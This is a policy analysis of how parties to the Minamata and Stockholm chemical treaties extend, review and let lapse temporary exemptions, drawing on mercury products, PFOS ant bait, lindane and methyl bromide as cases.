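India asked for five more years for six categories in a conference room paper, a document that delegations circulate during the meeting. India said it needed more time to apply the phase-out in rural and remote regions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 November 2025* (2025).

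This need differs from the other two because a substitute may be on sale in cities but unavailable, too expensive or hard to maintain in a remote clinic. That could justify an exemption for particular places or users, but it is a weaker reason to keep a product legal throughout the country.

### Objections and revisions

The three countries presented their requests on 4 November. Thailand said it needed to strengthen its national capacity to replace the products. Bangladesh cited a lack of current market data or of cost-effective alternatives. It said its request covered seven categories, perhaps because it now counted the three types of fluorescent lamp as one.

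The African Group replied that the requests did not appear to meet the convention's criteria. It wanted to refer all three countries to the Implementation and Compliance Committee, which helps parties that have trouble meeting their obligations. Switzerland, Uruguay and the Natural Resources Defense Council supported the referral. The United States argued that the COP should decide on the requests itself.

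If the COP had referred the three countries to the committee without extending their exemptions, the exemptions would have expired on 31 December 2025, and making or trading the products after that would have breached the treaty. The committee could still have helped the countries draw up plans, as it had with Mexico's chlor-alkali plants. An extension would keep the same activity lawful and remove much of the pressure to agree a plan with the committee.

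The International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN) objected to any extension. Its co-chair, Yuyun Ismawati, argued in IPEN's *Interventions* that twelve years had passed since the treaty's adoption and that governments had had more than five years to hold consultations and review their rules. She said that some countries with exemptions had received international funding to phase out mercury, and that many other parties had managed without "looking for excuses". IPEN also pointed out that earlier COPs had confirmed that alternatives were available, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

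IPEN's argument about time is strong against Thailand, whose main difficulty was unfinished regulation. It is weaker against Bangladesh, which had asked for funding for this work and been turned down, and IPEN did not say which of the countries had received money. Having alternatives on the world market also does not settle India's point about remote areas.

Ismawati also said that some countries imported mercury under their exemptions while exporting mercury to countries where small-scale gold miners use it, a concern the requests did not address. She gave no figures and named no country. IPEN wanted parties with exemptions to disclose where their mercury came from, publish the names of registered importers and exporters, and show how they stored mercury and controlled factory emissions. This information would help show whether mercury imported under an exemption for lamps or switches was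 also reaching gold mines.

The COP's president, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, asked the three countries to consult the other parties and seek consensus. He set up a separate small group to draft a procedure for future requests, as the African Group had proposed. By 6 November Bangladesh had submitted a revised request, and India had promised one for that evening, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 November 2025* (2025). The plenary granted all three requests the next day without further discussion. Other delegations therefore had less than a day to study India's final version.

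### What the parties granted

The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025) welcomes the two revised requests and their additional information on each part of Article 6(6), then extends the exemptions "as requested" by each country. It does not state that the requests met the criteria, and it attaches no milestones or reporting duties to the extensions.

The decision also does not name any products or end dates. It refers instead to three annexes in another document, UNEP/MC/COP.6/28, which define the legal scope of each extension. The Zero Mercury Working Group published its own list of the products but warned that the end dates may differ. On that list, Thailand kept everything it had asked for, but the other two countries kept less.

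| | Thailand | Bangladesh | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | Six categories | Nine rows of products | Six categories |
| Revised at the meeting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extended, according to the Zero Mercury Working Group | All six categories | Import only: batteries; switches and relays; pesticides, biocides and antiseptics; high-pressure mercury vapour lamps | Antiseptics; measuring devices; switches and relays; high-pressure mercury vapour lamps |

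If the list is accurate, Bangladesh gave up cosmetics, measuring devices and all three types of fluorescent lamp. For the products it kept, it also gave up manufacture and export. India went from six categories to four. All three countries had asked for five years, and Article 6 does not allow any of these extensions to run past 2030.

The criteria therefore had some effect, even though the COP refused no request. Objectors could point to specific missing information, and two governments supplied more of it within three days. The requests that changed also appear to have become narrower. It is unclear how much of this was due to the criteria, because the consultations were private. Bangladesh and India may have dropped products to win over particular delegations, or because they found on closer inspection that they did not need them. Thailand's request was the earliest and most detailed,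 and the COP approved it unchanged despite the weaknesses in its evidence. This suggests that delegates checked whether a government had addressed each topic more than whether its evidence showed a need.

Timing probably made refusal harder. The COP decided on 7 November, less than eight weeks before the exemptions were due to expire. If it had refused, the three governments would have had little time to stop imports, warn businesses and find other supplies, and some trade would probably have continued unlawfully. South Korea would have had thirteen months to adjust if the Stockholm parties had refused its request. An early decision makes refusal more realistic because the party has time to prepare.

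### A deadline for future requests

The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/6* (2025) adopted the procedure that the African Group had sought. A party should file its request "preferably" at least six months, and no less than two months, ahead of the last COP before its exemption expires. The request is expected to cover all three parts of Article 6(6) for each product or process. The secretariat may consult the party about the request, and the COP considers it at its next meeting.

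For a meeting that opened on 3 November 2025, the preferred date would have been 3 May and the minimum 3 September. None of the three requests would have met the preferred date. Thailand's, filed on 25 July, would have met the minimum with 40 days to spare. Bangladesh's would have met it only if the first letter had arrived by 3 September, five days before the actual deadline. The version that the secretariat circulated came too late. India's would almost certainly have missed the minimum, because it circulated as a conference room paper, and the secretariat had said that it would publish requests received by 8 September as information documents.

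The requirement to cover each product separately would have been a greater change for Bangladesh, which gave one set of answers for all its products. But the decision does not specify what happens if a request is late or incomplete, or whether a party can revise it. A party could therefore apparently file a request with little evidence on time and supply most of the evidence during the meeting, as happened in 2025. The parties did not adopt IPEN's proposals for disclosing mercury sources and traders.

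The new procedure is quicker and less demanding than the Stockholm timetable. It has no round of comments and does not require the secretariat to assess the evidence. If a party files at the two-month minimum, the others may have only about six weeks to read the request before the meeting. Having few staff was a real difficulty for Bangladesh, and the new procedure is easier for governments in that position. However, it leaves checking requests to whichever delegations have the time and expertise.

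The next important test may come from the five countries whose chlor-alkali exemptions expire at the end of 2030. COP-7 is due in June 2027. If the following meeting takes place two years later, it will be the last before those exemptions expire, and any requests to extend them will be due by about April 2029. If the meeting refused them, plant owners would have about eighteen months to convert or close, much longer than the three countries would have had in 2025.

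### Whether new members can still register

Paragraph 5 of decision MC-6/7 notes that, apart from the three countries' extensions, all registered exemptions for products with a 2020 phase-out date will expire after 31 December 2025. No state may register for one after that date, "in accordance with paragraph 8 of article 6". Earth Negotiations Bulletin and the Zero Mercury Working Group both say the paragraph covers Annexes A and B, but the decision mentions only Annex A.

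Article 6(8) is less absolute because it lets new members register for an exemption while any party still holds an extended one for the same product. The COP extended exemptions for switches and relays, so new members can still register for that category as long as at least one of the three countries keeps its exemption. Cosmetics are not on the Zero Mercury Working Group's list of extensions, so registration for them would be closed under both texts.

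Read literally, paragraph 5 takes away a right that the treaty gives to new members. The parties probably did not intend this, since the paragraph refers to Article 6(8) as its basis. One could also read the opening exception for the three countries' extensions as applying to the whole sentence, which would remove most of the conflict. Under either reading, a COP decision that merely "notes" a rule cannot amend the treaty, so Article 6(8) should prevail. The question affects only states that have not yet joined. Such a state would have a good legal argument for registering an exemption if it wanted to keep importing mercury switches, even though the COP's decision appears to rule that out.

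## How continuing need is reviewed

A party that wants an extension has to justify its own need, as South Korea did for its PFOS foam, and the COP's decision applies only to that party. The Stockholm Convention also provides for reviews of whole categories of use. POPRC gathers evidence for these reviews from governments, industry and campaign groups, and the COP can then narrow or remove the permission for all parties.

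A single request can rest on local facts, such as old stock or unfinished regulations. In a category review, the experts consider whether anyone still needs the use, so a use that industry has mostly given up is hard to defend. But if one large user still makes a good case, the permission may stay open to every party.

### What the experts examined in PFOS

PFOS repels water and oil and lowers the surface tension of liquids, so manufacturers put it in products from photographic film to fire-fighting foam. When the COP listed PFOS in 2009, it allowed eight acceptable purposes and twelve specific exemptions. Annex B required the parties to evaluate the continued need for all of them by 2015 and every four years after that.

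The first evaluation of the continued need for PFOS removed no acceptable purposes. The COP concluded in 2015 that parties might still need PFOS for those purposes, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Evaluation of the continued need for PFOS, its salts and PFOSF*. Six specific exemptions had closed by then, but only through the closing rule.

For the second evaluation, the Stockholm Convention's POPs Review Committee (POPRC) studied each use under three headings, defined in its *Report on the assessment of alternatives to perfluorooctane sulfonic acid* (2019). Availability meant that a substitute was on the market and ready to use, suitability that it performed about as well and was economically viable, and implementation that users had adopted it. The committee also screened 51 substitute substances and products, so that parties would not replace one persistent pollutant with another.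 It identified three substances that might meet the definition of a POP, but the data were too weak to be sure.

A judgement about substitutes can go out of date quickly. Before PFOS was listed, an evaluation summarised by the Stockholm Convention secretariat found no technically feasible alternatives to it for photo-imaging, semiconductors or aviation hydraulic fluids. By early 2018, a European imaging association expected its members to stop using PFOS by 2019. Digital photography had helped by reducing demand for film.

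A foam manufacturers' association told the committee that safe and effective alternatives were available worldwide and that the exemption for fire-fighting foam was no longer needed. Commercial airports in Norway and Sweden had switched to fluorine-free foam. But many other users had moved to short-chain fluorinated chemicals, which the committee considered unsuitable for health and environmental reasons. It therefore recommended allowing some time to switch to fluorine-free foam.

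The committee had very little evidence about some uses. China was the only party still registered for PFOS in photo masks, the stencils used to make computer chips, and the committee had no data on how much China used or when it might stop. The committee recommended removing the permission anyway, because the industry had largely abandoned the use. A party that supplied no evidence could therefore lose its permission.

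### Decision SC-9/4

The COP followed almost all of this advice in decision SC-9/4, reprinted in the UK Government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024).

| Permission before the decision | POPRC's advice | What the COP did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable purposes: photo-imaging, two semiconductor uses, aviation hydraulic fluids, certain medical devices | Remove | Removed |
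| Acceptable purpose: hard-metal plating in closed-loop systems | Convert to a specific exemption | Converted |
| Acceptable purpose: fire-fighting foam | Convert, for liquid-fuel fires and foam "already in installed systems" | Converted, but without the word "already" |
| Acceptable purpose: bait against leaf-cutting ants | Keep, for agriculture only | Kept, for agriculture only |
| Six remaining specific exemptions, including decorative plating and fire-ant insecticides | Remove | Removed |

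Converting a permission into an exemption gave it an end date. The revised entry also allows no production of PFOS for plating or foam, which cut off new supplies. Parties registered for the foam exemption could no longer use the foam in training, and could test it only where they contained all releases. By the end of 2022, parties with the capacity to do so were to restrict its use to sites where they could contain releases. In 2025 POPRC's chair, Peter Dawson, said that the plating and foam exemptions would expire by the end of that year, apart from South Korea's extension for foam.

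### The bait that stayed

Leaf-cutting ants of the genera *Atta* and *Acromyrmex* live in Latin America and the southern United States, where they damage crops, pasture and plantation trees. Growers control them with pellets containing sulfluramid, an insecticide made from PFOSF, a close chemical relative of PFOS. Sulfluramid can break down into PFOS in the soil. According to *Dinâmica ambiental da “sulfluramida”*, a presentation by Regitano, a soil scientist at the University of São Paulo, sulfluramid was first registered in 1989 as an alternative to mirex, which the Stockholm Convention later banned.

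Brazil is the main producer and user of sulfluramid on record. Its reported production rose 22 per cent, from 28,684 kilograms in 2013 to 35,090 in 2017. Domestic use also rose 22 per cent, from 27,165 to 33,186 kilograms, although the Stockholm Convention POPs Review Committee gives the increase as 16 per cent. Exports, mostly to other countries in the region, grew from 859 to 1,064 kilograms. Sulfluramid baits held about 95 per cent of Brazil's ant-bait market.

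The register does not accurately show who needs the bait. In May 2018 it listed two parties for this use, Brazil and Vietnam, although leaf-cutting ants do not live in Vietnam. It omitted several countries that imported Brazilian bait. In a decision republished by InforMEA, the COP has since reminded parties to register if they use the bait.

Brazil reported trials of more than a dozen alternative insecticides, none of which worked against all species of leaf-cutting ants in all settings. Fipronil was registered in Brazil only for certain *Atta* species and appeared to harm a wider range of other animals. Hydramethylnon, the only widely available bait for these ants in the United States, was about 30 per cent effective in one assessment and needed repeated applications. Deltamethrin powder could destroy young nests but clogged in wet soil and did not reach the bottom of large nests. Fogging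 with permethrin worked on mature *Atta* colonies but required special equipment and at least three workers.

Methods without synthetic insecticides were promising but less proven at scale. Digging out the queen works in small areas during the third and fourth months after the mating flight, while she is still about 20 centimetres underground. Brazilian organic farmers used a registered bait made from a plant extract. In a field trial, neem-oil baits reduced foraging by 75.5 per cent in *Atta* and 83.5 per cent in *Acromyrmex*, though they did not kill the colonies. In Costa Rica, coffee farms with a complex mix of plants lost less than 1 per cent of their leaves to the ants, compared with 40 per cent on farms that grew only coffee.

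Whether an exemption is still needed depends largely on what counts as a substitute. Brazil wanted a single product that worked on every species at every scale, and by that standard nothing could replace sulfluramid. A group of experts working under the convention instead recommended different methods for different situations: barriers or digging for small orchards, powder for small nests, fogging for badly infested land before planting, and sulfluramid bait for everything else. The COP could have written those distinctions into the annex, which would have let large plantations keep using the bait while ending its use where other methods were adequate.

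The only new limit on where growers could use the bait was "agricultural use only". The campaign network PAN had found sellers in Brazilian cities advertising sulfluramid for other kinds of ants, although Brazil's regulator authorised agricultural use only against the two leaf-cutting genera, according to the Brazilian government's *Sulfluramida* (2015). The limit is still broad. The World Rainforest Movement, which campaigns against industrial tree plantations, points out that agricultural use includes tree monocultures. The group says that POPRC accepted arguments from agriculture ministry officials allied with industry. Much of the evidence against the alternatives came from Brazil, but the committee recorded that its sources disagreed about whether sulfluramid was needed.

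The evidence of contamination has grown. In a laboratory study of soil planted with carrots, up to 34 per cent of pure sulfluramid turned into PFOS. With a commercial bait the yield reached 277 per cent, so the bait must have contained other substances that also form PFOS. Brazil replied that there was little information on tropical soils. Another team then found PFOS in soil, water, sediment and leaves from a Brazilian farming region where growers were thought to use the bait. More recently, Embrapa, Brazil's state agricultural research corporation, reported preliminary findings of 45 to 5,800 nanograms of PFOS per gram of dry weight in the livers of anteaters killed on roads. Anteaters eat mainly ants, so the bait is a plausible source, but the measurements do not rule out others.

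### Reviews since 2019

The third evaluation, in 2023, left the bait's status unchanged. The COP encouraged parties to research alternatives and monitor sulfluramid and its breakdown products, much as POPRC had advised four years earlier. In field trials published in 2024, baits containing isocycloseram, a newer insecticide, were highly effective against three leaf-cutting ant species. Most earlier candidates had done worse, but results for only three species do not meet the standard that Brazil had set.

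Pressure for an end date grew when POPRC began preparing the fourth evaluation. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) records that Valentina Bertato, the Belgian member, wanted the committee to consider converting the acceptable purpose into a time-limited specific exemption. The Swiss member and a British observer favoured moving PFOS from Annex B to Annex A, which lists chemicals for elimination.

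Supply may run out before the question of continuing need is decided. The International Panel on Chemical Pollution, a network of scientists, told the same meeting that Brazil's imports of PFOS and PFOSF from China had fallen to zero in 2023 and 2024. An observer from China said that, as of December 2023, the country no longer produced, imported or exported either chemical. Brazilian bait makers must therefore be running down stocks, making the raw material themselves or buying it elsewhere. The Dutch member warned that other parties might still be producing it.

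In April 2026 the Stockholm Convention secretariat invited comments on a draft of POPRC's new assessment. Its list of replies includes comments from eight governments, including Brazil, and from IPEN, Ibá (which represents Brazil's planted-tree industry) and ABRAISCA, the bait makers' association, which sent three documents. POPRC had the evaluation on its agenda for 21 to 25 September 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. The COP is due to decide in 2027, eighteen years after the listing. Until then, the bait remains a permitted use with no end date.

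### What "need" can mean

The dispute over sulfluramid is hard to resolve partly because "continuing need" covers several questions, and each calls for different evidence.

The easiest question to answer is whether a substitute exists, since a catalogue or product register may be enough. Substitutes clearly exist for the chemical used to control leaf-cutting ants.

It takes field trials to determine whether a substitute works in a particular place, and the answer can vary with the species, the soil and the size of the farm. Most of the disagreement over sulfluramid is about whether substitutes work under local conditions. An expert committee can help by checking whether a trial resembles the conditions growers face, but it can help less when the government defending the use also supplies most of the trials.

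Whether a substitute is affordable depends on whose costs reviewers count. Alternatives to PFOS foam cost less than $1,000 extra per kilogram in one estimate cited by POPRC, and sometimes nothing extra, while cleaning up contamination could cost well over $10,000 per kilogram. The user who pays for the substitute often does not pay for the clean-up, so a review that considers only the user's budget will make a banned chemical look cheaper than it is.

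POPRC's three headings do not cover whether a use is worth having at all. Neither do the criteria listed in a Brazilian government presentation on sulfluramid, which include technical viability, health and environmental effects, and cost against benefit. A committee can find that eucalyptus growers have no equally good bait without considering how much eucalyptus a country should plant.

One way to judge whether a use is still needed is the "essential use" test, which comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1992 its parties agreed that a use of a banned substance would count as essential only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if no feasible and acceptable alternative was available. They later applied the test to chlorofluorocarbons in asthma inhalers, among other uses. In 2019 the environmental chemist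 Ian Cousins and his colleagues proposed applying it to PFAS, the large family of fluorinated chemicals that includes PFOS. Even an essential use need not be permanent. *Be restrictive with derogations for uses of PFAS in the new EU-ban*, a Stockholm University policy brief on a proposed European ban, argues that exceptions should last only long enough for users to switch to something safer.

The main objection to reviewing whether society needs a use is that no one is an expert on what society needs. A toxicologist can say whether a waterproof coating sheds PFAS, but has no special authority on whether people should own waterproof jackets. Governments may also call any large industry critical, and Brazil has described controlling leaf-cutting ants as "essential for Brazilian agribusiness". This is a strong reason not to leave the decision to a technical panel, but a weaker reason to avoid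 the question, because a COP that renews an exemption has already decided, at least by implication, that the use is worth its harm. Governments can make that judgement openly and leave the experts to assess the substitutes.

### Methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol is also a useful comparison with PFOS, because its experts advise on quantities. Growers used methyl bromide, a gas, to clear soil of pests, weeds and fungi before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Because it damages the ozone layer, developed countries had to end its production and import in 2005, and developing countries in 2015, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical.

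Under criteria the parties adopted in 1997, a government has to show that losing methyl bromide for a particular use would cause significant market disruption. It also has to show that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances, and that it is working to develop or approve substitutes. This test is easier to satisfy than the essential-use test because the government doesn't have to prove that society needs the crop.

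Each request states an amount, usually for one year. A panel of specialists, the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, examines the request and may recommend all, part or none of that amount. It may recommend less if, for example, growers could use lower doses by covering the soil with plastic film that holds the gas in. The parties then decide. For 2005, the first year, governments asked for nearly 19,000 tonnes and the parties approved about 16,000. By the early 2020s the approved total was below 100 tonnes a year, even though developing countries had joined the scheme.

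The panel's review was only one reason for this fall of more than 99 per cent. Growers adopted other fumigants, grafted plants and soilless growing methods. The European Union ended its use by 2010 under its pesticide rules. Governments also bargained over the amounts. In 2003 the parties could not agree on the first exemptions, largely because of the size of the American request, and had to settle them at a special meeting in March 2004.

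One large use of methyl bromide never came under this review. Exporters and border authorities fumigate goods such as timber and grain to stop pests from spreading, and the Protocol doesn't limit how much they use. That use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year while critical uses have fallen, which suggests that annual review made a difference. But border fumigation also has fewer accepted substitutes, because importing countries often require a specific treatment. Some American nurseries also fumigate their soil under the quarantine rules, so the fall in critical uses somewhat overstates the fall in farm use.

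### Whether expert review changes the outcome

In the PFOS case, POPRC's advice clearly shaped the law. The COP adopted most of it, some of it word for word, and turned a voluntary decline into a ban that later buyers could not reverse by registering again. It is less clear whether the review reduced PFOS use, because most of the industries concerned were already giving it up. The one permission that stayed open-ended was for a growing use with an organised industry behind it. The reason may be the industry's political strength or a real lack of substitutes, and either would lead to the same recommendation.

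Parties have been less willing to follow the committee when they wanted more exemptions. The COP that added exemptions to the chlorpyrifos listing in 2025 also gave UV-328 a new exemption, for certain tapes, adhesives and coatings on aircraft, without asking the committee to review it. Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, said several countries had examined their own uses only after the committee had finished, and sectors such as defence had not supplied information. Joswa Aoudou, the member from Cameroon, said the committee had ignored some requests despite the evidence for them.

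Two treaties and two groups of chemicals are too few to show how much expert review achieves by itself. Growers who used methyl bromide and Brazilian bait makers faced different pests, markets and national rules. But the way the permissions work may explain part of the contrast. Methyl bromide users had to justify a quantity almost every year, and the parties could approve a smaller amount if the case was only partly convincing. The Stockholm parties review sulfluramid every four years and set no limit on quantity, so Brazil could increase its production by 22 per cent without asking for approval.

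## How many exemptions lapsed, and what lapse shows

Most exemptions under both treaties have ended without their holders asking for more time. Exemptions held by 24 parties have ended under the Stockholm Convention since 2009, and only South Korea has ever requested an extension. Under the Minamata Convention, 13 parties held exemptions for products, and 10 of those parties let all of theirs expire. It is less certain that the exempted uses ended too, because governments report much more about the exemptions they hold than about what factories and farms do afterwards.

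### Lapse and entrenchment

An exemption lapses when its end date passes and the COP has not extended it. If a party withdraws its exemption before that date, the exemption has not lapsed, and the Stockholm Convention's *Expiration and Withdrawal* page treats withdrawal and expiry separately. An exemption also hasn't lapsed in any useful sense if the party replaces it with a new entry for the same use. A lapse changes only what the party may lawfully do. The use may have stopped years earlier or may continue unlawfully.

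A permission is entrenched when it outlasts its original justification because those who benefit from it can keep it in place. An old permission is not entrenched if its justification still holds. A permission that nobody has bothered to remove is not entrenched either, since one determined government might be enough to end it.

The most important test for entrenchment is whether the original reason for the exemption still holds. If a party registered because no substitute existed, the question is whether one now exists for the same use in the same conditions. A second test is whether the use is shrinking, since an exemption is supposed to give users time to switch. Growing use is a warning sign but not proof, because a worse pest outbreak can increase a real need. A third test is whether the beneficiary controls whether the exemption continues, for example by supplying most of the evidence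 or being able to block its end.

South Korea's fire-fighting foam does fairly well on these tests. The country could not extend its own exemption and had already banned new foam, so its stock could only shrink. Sulfluramid ant bait does worse, because Brazil was producing more of it and supplied much of the evidence against the alternatives. But experts still disagree about whether growers need the bait, so it is too early to call that permission entrenched.

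Legal scholars have studied the same problem in national law, where a "sunset clause" ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Critics often say that legislatures renew such laws routinely. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after the Birmingham pub bombings, and kept renewing or re-enacting it until it passed permanent legislation in 2000. The United States Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2015. Rebecca Kysar (2006), in *The Sun Also Rises*, argues that end dates in the tax code can encourage lobbying, because those who benefit have to win support again at each renewal. Jacob Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, is more favourable, partly because a legislature that has to decide again can use what it has learned since.

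Famous examples of renewal can't show how often temporary laws are renewed, because people remember the ones that lasted. Routine renewal is also harder under the treaties than in Congress, which could extend dozens of tax breaks in one bill by majority vote. A party to either convention has to file its own request and, in practice, gets the extension only if no other party objects.

### The Stockholm count

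The Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* page lists the entries that have ended. An entry is one party's permission to produce or use a chemical for a particular purpose, and production and use usually have separate entries. Eleven entries for the original chemicals ended on 17 May 2009, and another 148 have expired or been withdrawn since.

| Chemical | Entries ended | Parties |
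|---|---|---|
| Chlordane, mirex, and DDT for making dicofol (all 2009) | 11 | 5 |
| PFOS | 71 | 11 |
| PFOA | 36 | 6 |
| HBCD, a flame retardant in insulation foam | 11 | 7 |
| Decabromodiphenyl ether | 9 | 6 |
| Endosulfan, an insecticide | 5 | 4 |
| Older brominated flame retardants, in recycled articles | 5 | 3 |
| Lindane | 4 | 4 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 3 | 2 |
| Pentachlorophenol | 2 | 1 |
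| Polychlorinated naphthalenes, a group of industrial chemicals | 2 | 1 |

Some of the exemptions that ended in 2009 covered active industries. Six factories in China were producing about 500 tonnes of chlordane oil a year, nearly all of it to protect buildings from termites. Australia used mirex baits against the giant termite in its northern regions while researchers looked for a substitute. But many of the exemptions in the original treaty, including those for aldrin, dieldrin and heptachlor, had no registered party when they ended.

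The total of 159 entries makes the record look larger than it is. Viet Nam accounts for 37 because it registered for all twelve of the original PFOS exemptions and listed production and use separately for each. Counting each party only once per chemical or group in the table, with the three original chemicals counted separately, reduces the total to 52.

A few entries did not strictly lapse. Nigeria withdrew its lindane entry early. Viet Nam's first entry for recycling articles containing older flame retardants expired, but the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* now lists the country again for that use, with an end date of 2030. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Withdrawal from the Register of specific exemptions* page, Brazil withdrew its entries for PFOS in metal plating on 21 August 2015, five days before most other parties' entries expired, and replaced them.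 The new entries ran until August 2017, although the COP had not granted an extension.

The list of ended exemptions also leaves out some withdrawals. The European Union and Canada gave up their exemptions for recycling articles containing the older flame retardants in 2019 and 2020. These corrections are minor compared with the main result, which is that the COP has extended only two entries, both South Korea's.

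The closing rule has had a wider effect than the individual lapses because it closes an exemption to every country. By 2019 it had closed all twelve specific exemptions that came with the 2009 listing of PFOS. Decision SC-7/1 recorded the first six closures in 2015. The Stockholm Convention COP later recorded that the exemptions for HBCD, pentachlorophenol and endosulfan had closed. Another COP decision closed those for short-chain chlorinated paraffins from 18 December 2023, and decision SC-12/1 added further uses to those closed in 2025.

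### Lindane medicines

Doctors have used the insecticide lindane in lotions and shampoos for head lice and scabies. When the parties to the Stockholm Convention listed it in 2009, they allowed a specific exemption for these medicines as a second-line treatment, for patients the usual medicine has not helped, and four parties registered for the exemption.

| Party | Reason given | How the exemption ended |
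|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | No alternative | Withdrawn, October 2012 |
| Sri Lanka | No alternatives | Expired, August 2015 |
| Canada | Small remaining use, to end within five years | Expired, April 2016 |
| China, for Hong Kong and Macau | No appropriate alternatives, and a transition would take time | Expired, March 2019 |

Three of the four claimed that they had no alternative, yet none asked for an extension. Nigeria's case is the easiest to explain. It registered in June 2011 and withdrew sixteen months later, in a notice that listed other medicines. It had also been discouraging lindane use because lindane was toxic and lice and mites were becoming resistant to it. The substitutes probably existed when Nigeria registered, and the government needed time to identify and promote them.

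Canada did what it had planned when it registered. Sri Lanka and China may have found substitutes as well, or their doctors may have kept using old stock. Only Sri Lanka gave a quantity, 137 kilograms, so nobody can compare use at the start and end of the exemptions.

In spring 2019, a few weeks after China's exemption expired, the COP noted that parties could no longer register exemptions for lindane medicines. No expert committee had to conclude that patients no longer needed the drug. The rule worked well here because the use was small and unpopular. But if lice became resistant to the other treatments, a health ministry that wanted lindane back would have to persuade the parties to amend Annex A.

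### The Minamata count

The Minamata record is simpler because all the product exemptions had the same end date, 31 December 2025. The Minamata Convention secretariat reported in summer 2025 that the holders were Argentina, Bangladesh, Botswana, Canada, China, Eswatini, Ghana, India, Iran, Lesotho, Madagascar, Peru and Thailand. Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked for more time and received it. The other ten did not ask, and the COP confirmed that their exemptions would expire on schedule.

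An exemption for a manufacturing process, the use of a mercury catalyst to make the industrial chemical acetaldehyde, had already lapsed in 2023, five years after the phase-out date. No party had requested an extension, since the requests in November 2025 were the first the COP had received.

Someone could therefore report that the COPs have granted every request, and someone else that most exemptions have lapsed, and both would be right.

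| | Stockholm, 2009–2025 | Minamata products, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties with exemptions that ended or came up for extension | 24 | 13 |
| Asked for an extension | 1 | 3 |
| Received one | 1 | 3 |
| Never asked | 23 | 10 |

The COPs approved all four requests, but that does not show how they would have treated the other 33 cases, in which governments did not ask. Some of those governments no longer needed the exemption. Others may have expected a refusal, lacked the staff to prepare a request, or paid little attention to the date.

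Even the parties that won extensions did not keep all their exemptions. Bangladesh and India appear to have dropped several product categories during the negotiations. South Korea extended its exemption for PFOA in fire-fighting foam, but the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* for PFOA listed eight other South Korean entries due to end on 2 June 2026, including those for semiconductors, protective textiles and medical devices. The COP did not meet between May 2025 and that date, so it could not have extended them.

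Before 2025 neither COP had extended any temporary exemptions, so these figures do not support the claim that such exemptions are routinely renewed. They are consistent with a narrower worry that a government that requests an extension can expect to get one, but four requests are too few to tell whether that will continue.

### What happens after the date

In a few cases there is good evidence that the expiry date changed what a government did. China produced and used HBCD in building insulation under an exemption that ended on 26 December 2021. In December 2016, its government announced that production, use, import and export would all stop on that day. The European Union registered 13,000 tonnes of HBCD a year and chose an end date of August 2017, when the authorisation under its own chemicals law would run out. In both cases industry faced a domestic ban as well as a treaty deadline, and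 the domestic ban is what inspectors can enforce.

Other governments have been slow to pass the laws they need. According to *New mercury-added products to be phased out globally by 2025*, an article written before September 2023, 33 of the 113 parties that submitted national reports (29 per cent) had not taken measures to meet the 2020 deadline for mercury products. Some of the 33 may have held exemptions, which would have given them until 2025, but only 13 parties ever held one. At least 20 therefore had neither an exemption nor measures to carry out the ban.

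This figure needs care because a government without a law may have no mercury thermometers left to ban, and one with a law may not enforce it. The parties that did not report may have done worse than those that did. Because most of the 33 had never registered for an exemption, the figure shows how parties respond to a phase-out date, which may differ from how former exemption holders respond to an expiry. Full national reports come only every four years, and those due at the end of 2025 cover the period up to 2024, so it will be some time before anyone knows what the ten governments did after their exemptions ended.

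However, the figure gives some reason to be wary of counting lapses as successes. A government that doesn't enforce the ban has little need for an exemption, so it may let one expire without changing anything. Thailand and Bangladesh had weak cases for an extension, but by asking for one they at least acknowledged that the deadline applied to them and opened their plans to criticism.

PCBs show how a use can outlast a deadline when the chemical is inside equipment already in place. Annex A set a 2025 deadline for parties to take this equipment out of use and a 2028 goal for managing the resulting waste safely. Lisa Melymuk and colleagues (2022), in *Persistent Problem*, estimated that more than 10 million tonnes of PCB-containing material remained worldwide, mostly in countries that could not manage the waste. They judged that at most 30 per cent of countries were on track for 2028.

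Some countries have made much faster progress. The same study found that Czechia and the Canadian province of Ontario had cut their stocks of pure PCBs by 99 per cent in ten years. Stocks in the United States, which is not a party, had fallen by only about 3 per cent since 2006. Joining the convention may have helped Czechia and Canada, but they also had money, inventories and disposal plants, which many other parties lack.

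The 2025 date is a target for removing equipment, so missing it does not make the permission lapse. The Stockholm Convention secretariat's list of available exemptions, updated after the COP of May 2025, still includes PCB equipment in use. An expiry date might have put more pressure on governments, but countries that could not afford incinerators or new transformers would have gone from making slow progress to breaching the convention.

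A use can also continue lawfully under a different rule after its exemption lapses, as when India went on making dicofol from DDT after its specific exemption ended in 2009. The register shows only the final date, so it can also hide a postponement. The UK had planned to end one of its PFOA exemptions on 4 July 2023, earlier than the treaty required. On 29 June 2023 the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (2023) moved the date to 3 December 2025. The dates in the Stockholm register indicate that this was the exemption for textiles that protect workers from dangerous liquids. The European Union and Norway ended theirs in July 2023. The UK needed no decision from the COP because the new date was within the original five years, so the extra 29 months do not count as an extension.

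### Which uses governments register

The high rate of lapse may reflect which uses governments registered. If they register mainly for uses that are already declining, most exemptions will expire regardless of the treaty. To test this, a researcher would need figures on how much of each chemical parties used when they registered and when the exemption ended, but none of the 107 ended entries for PFOS and PFOA includes a quantity.

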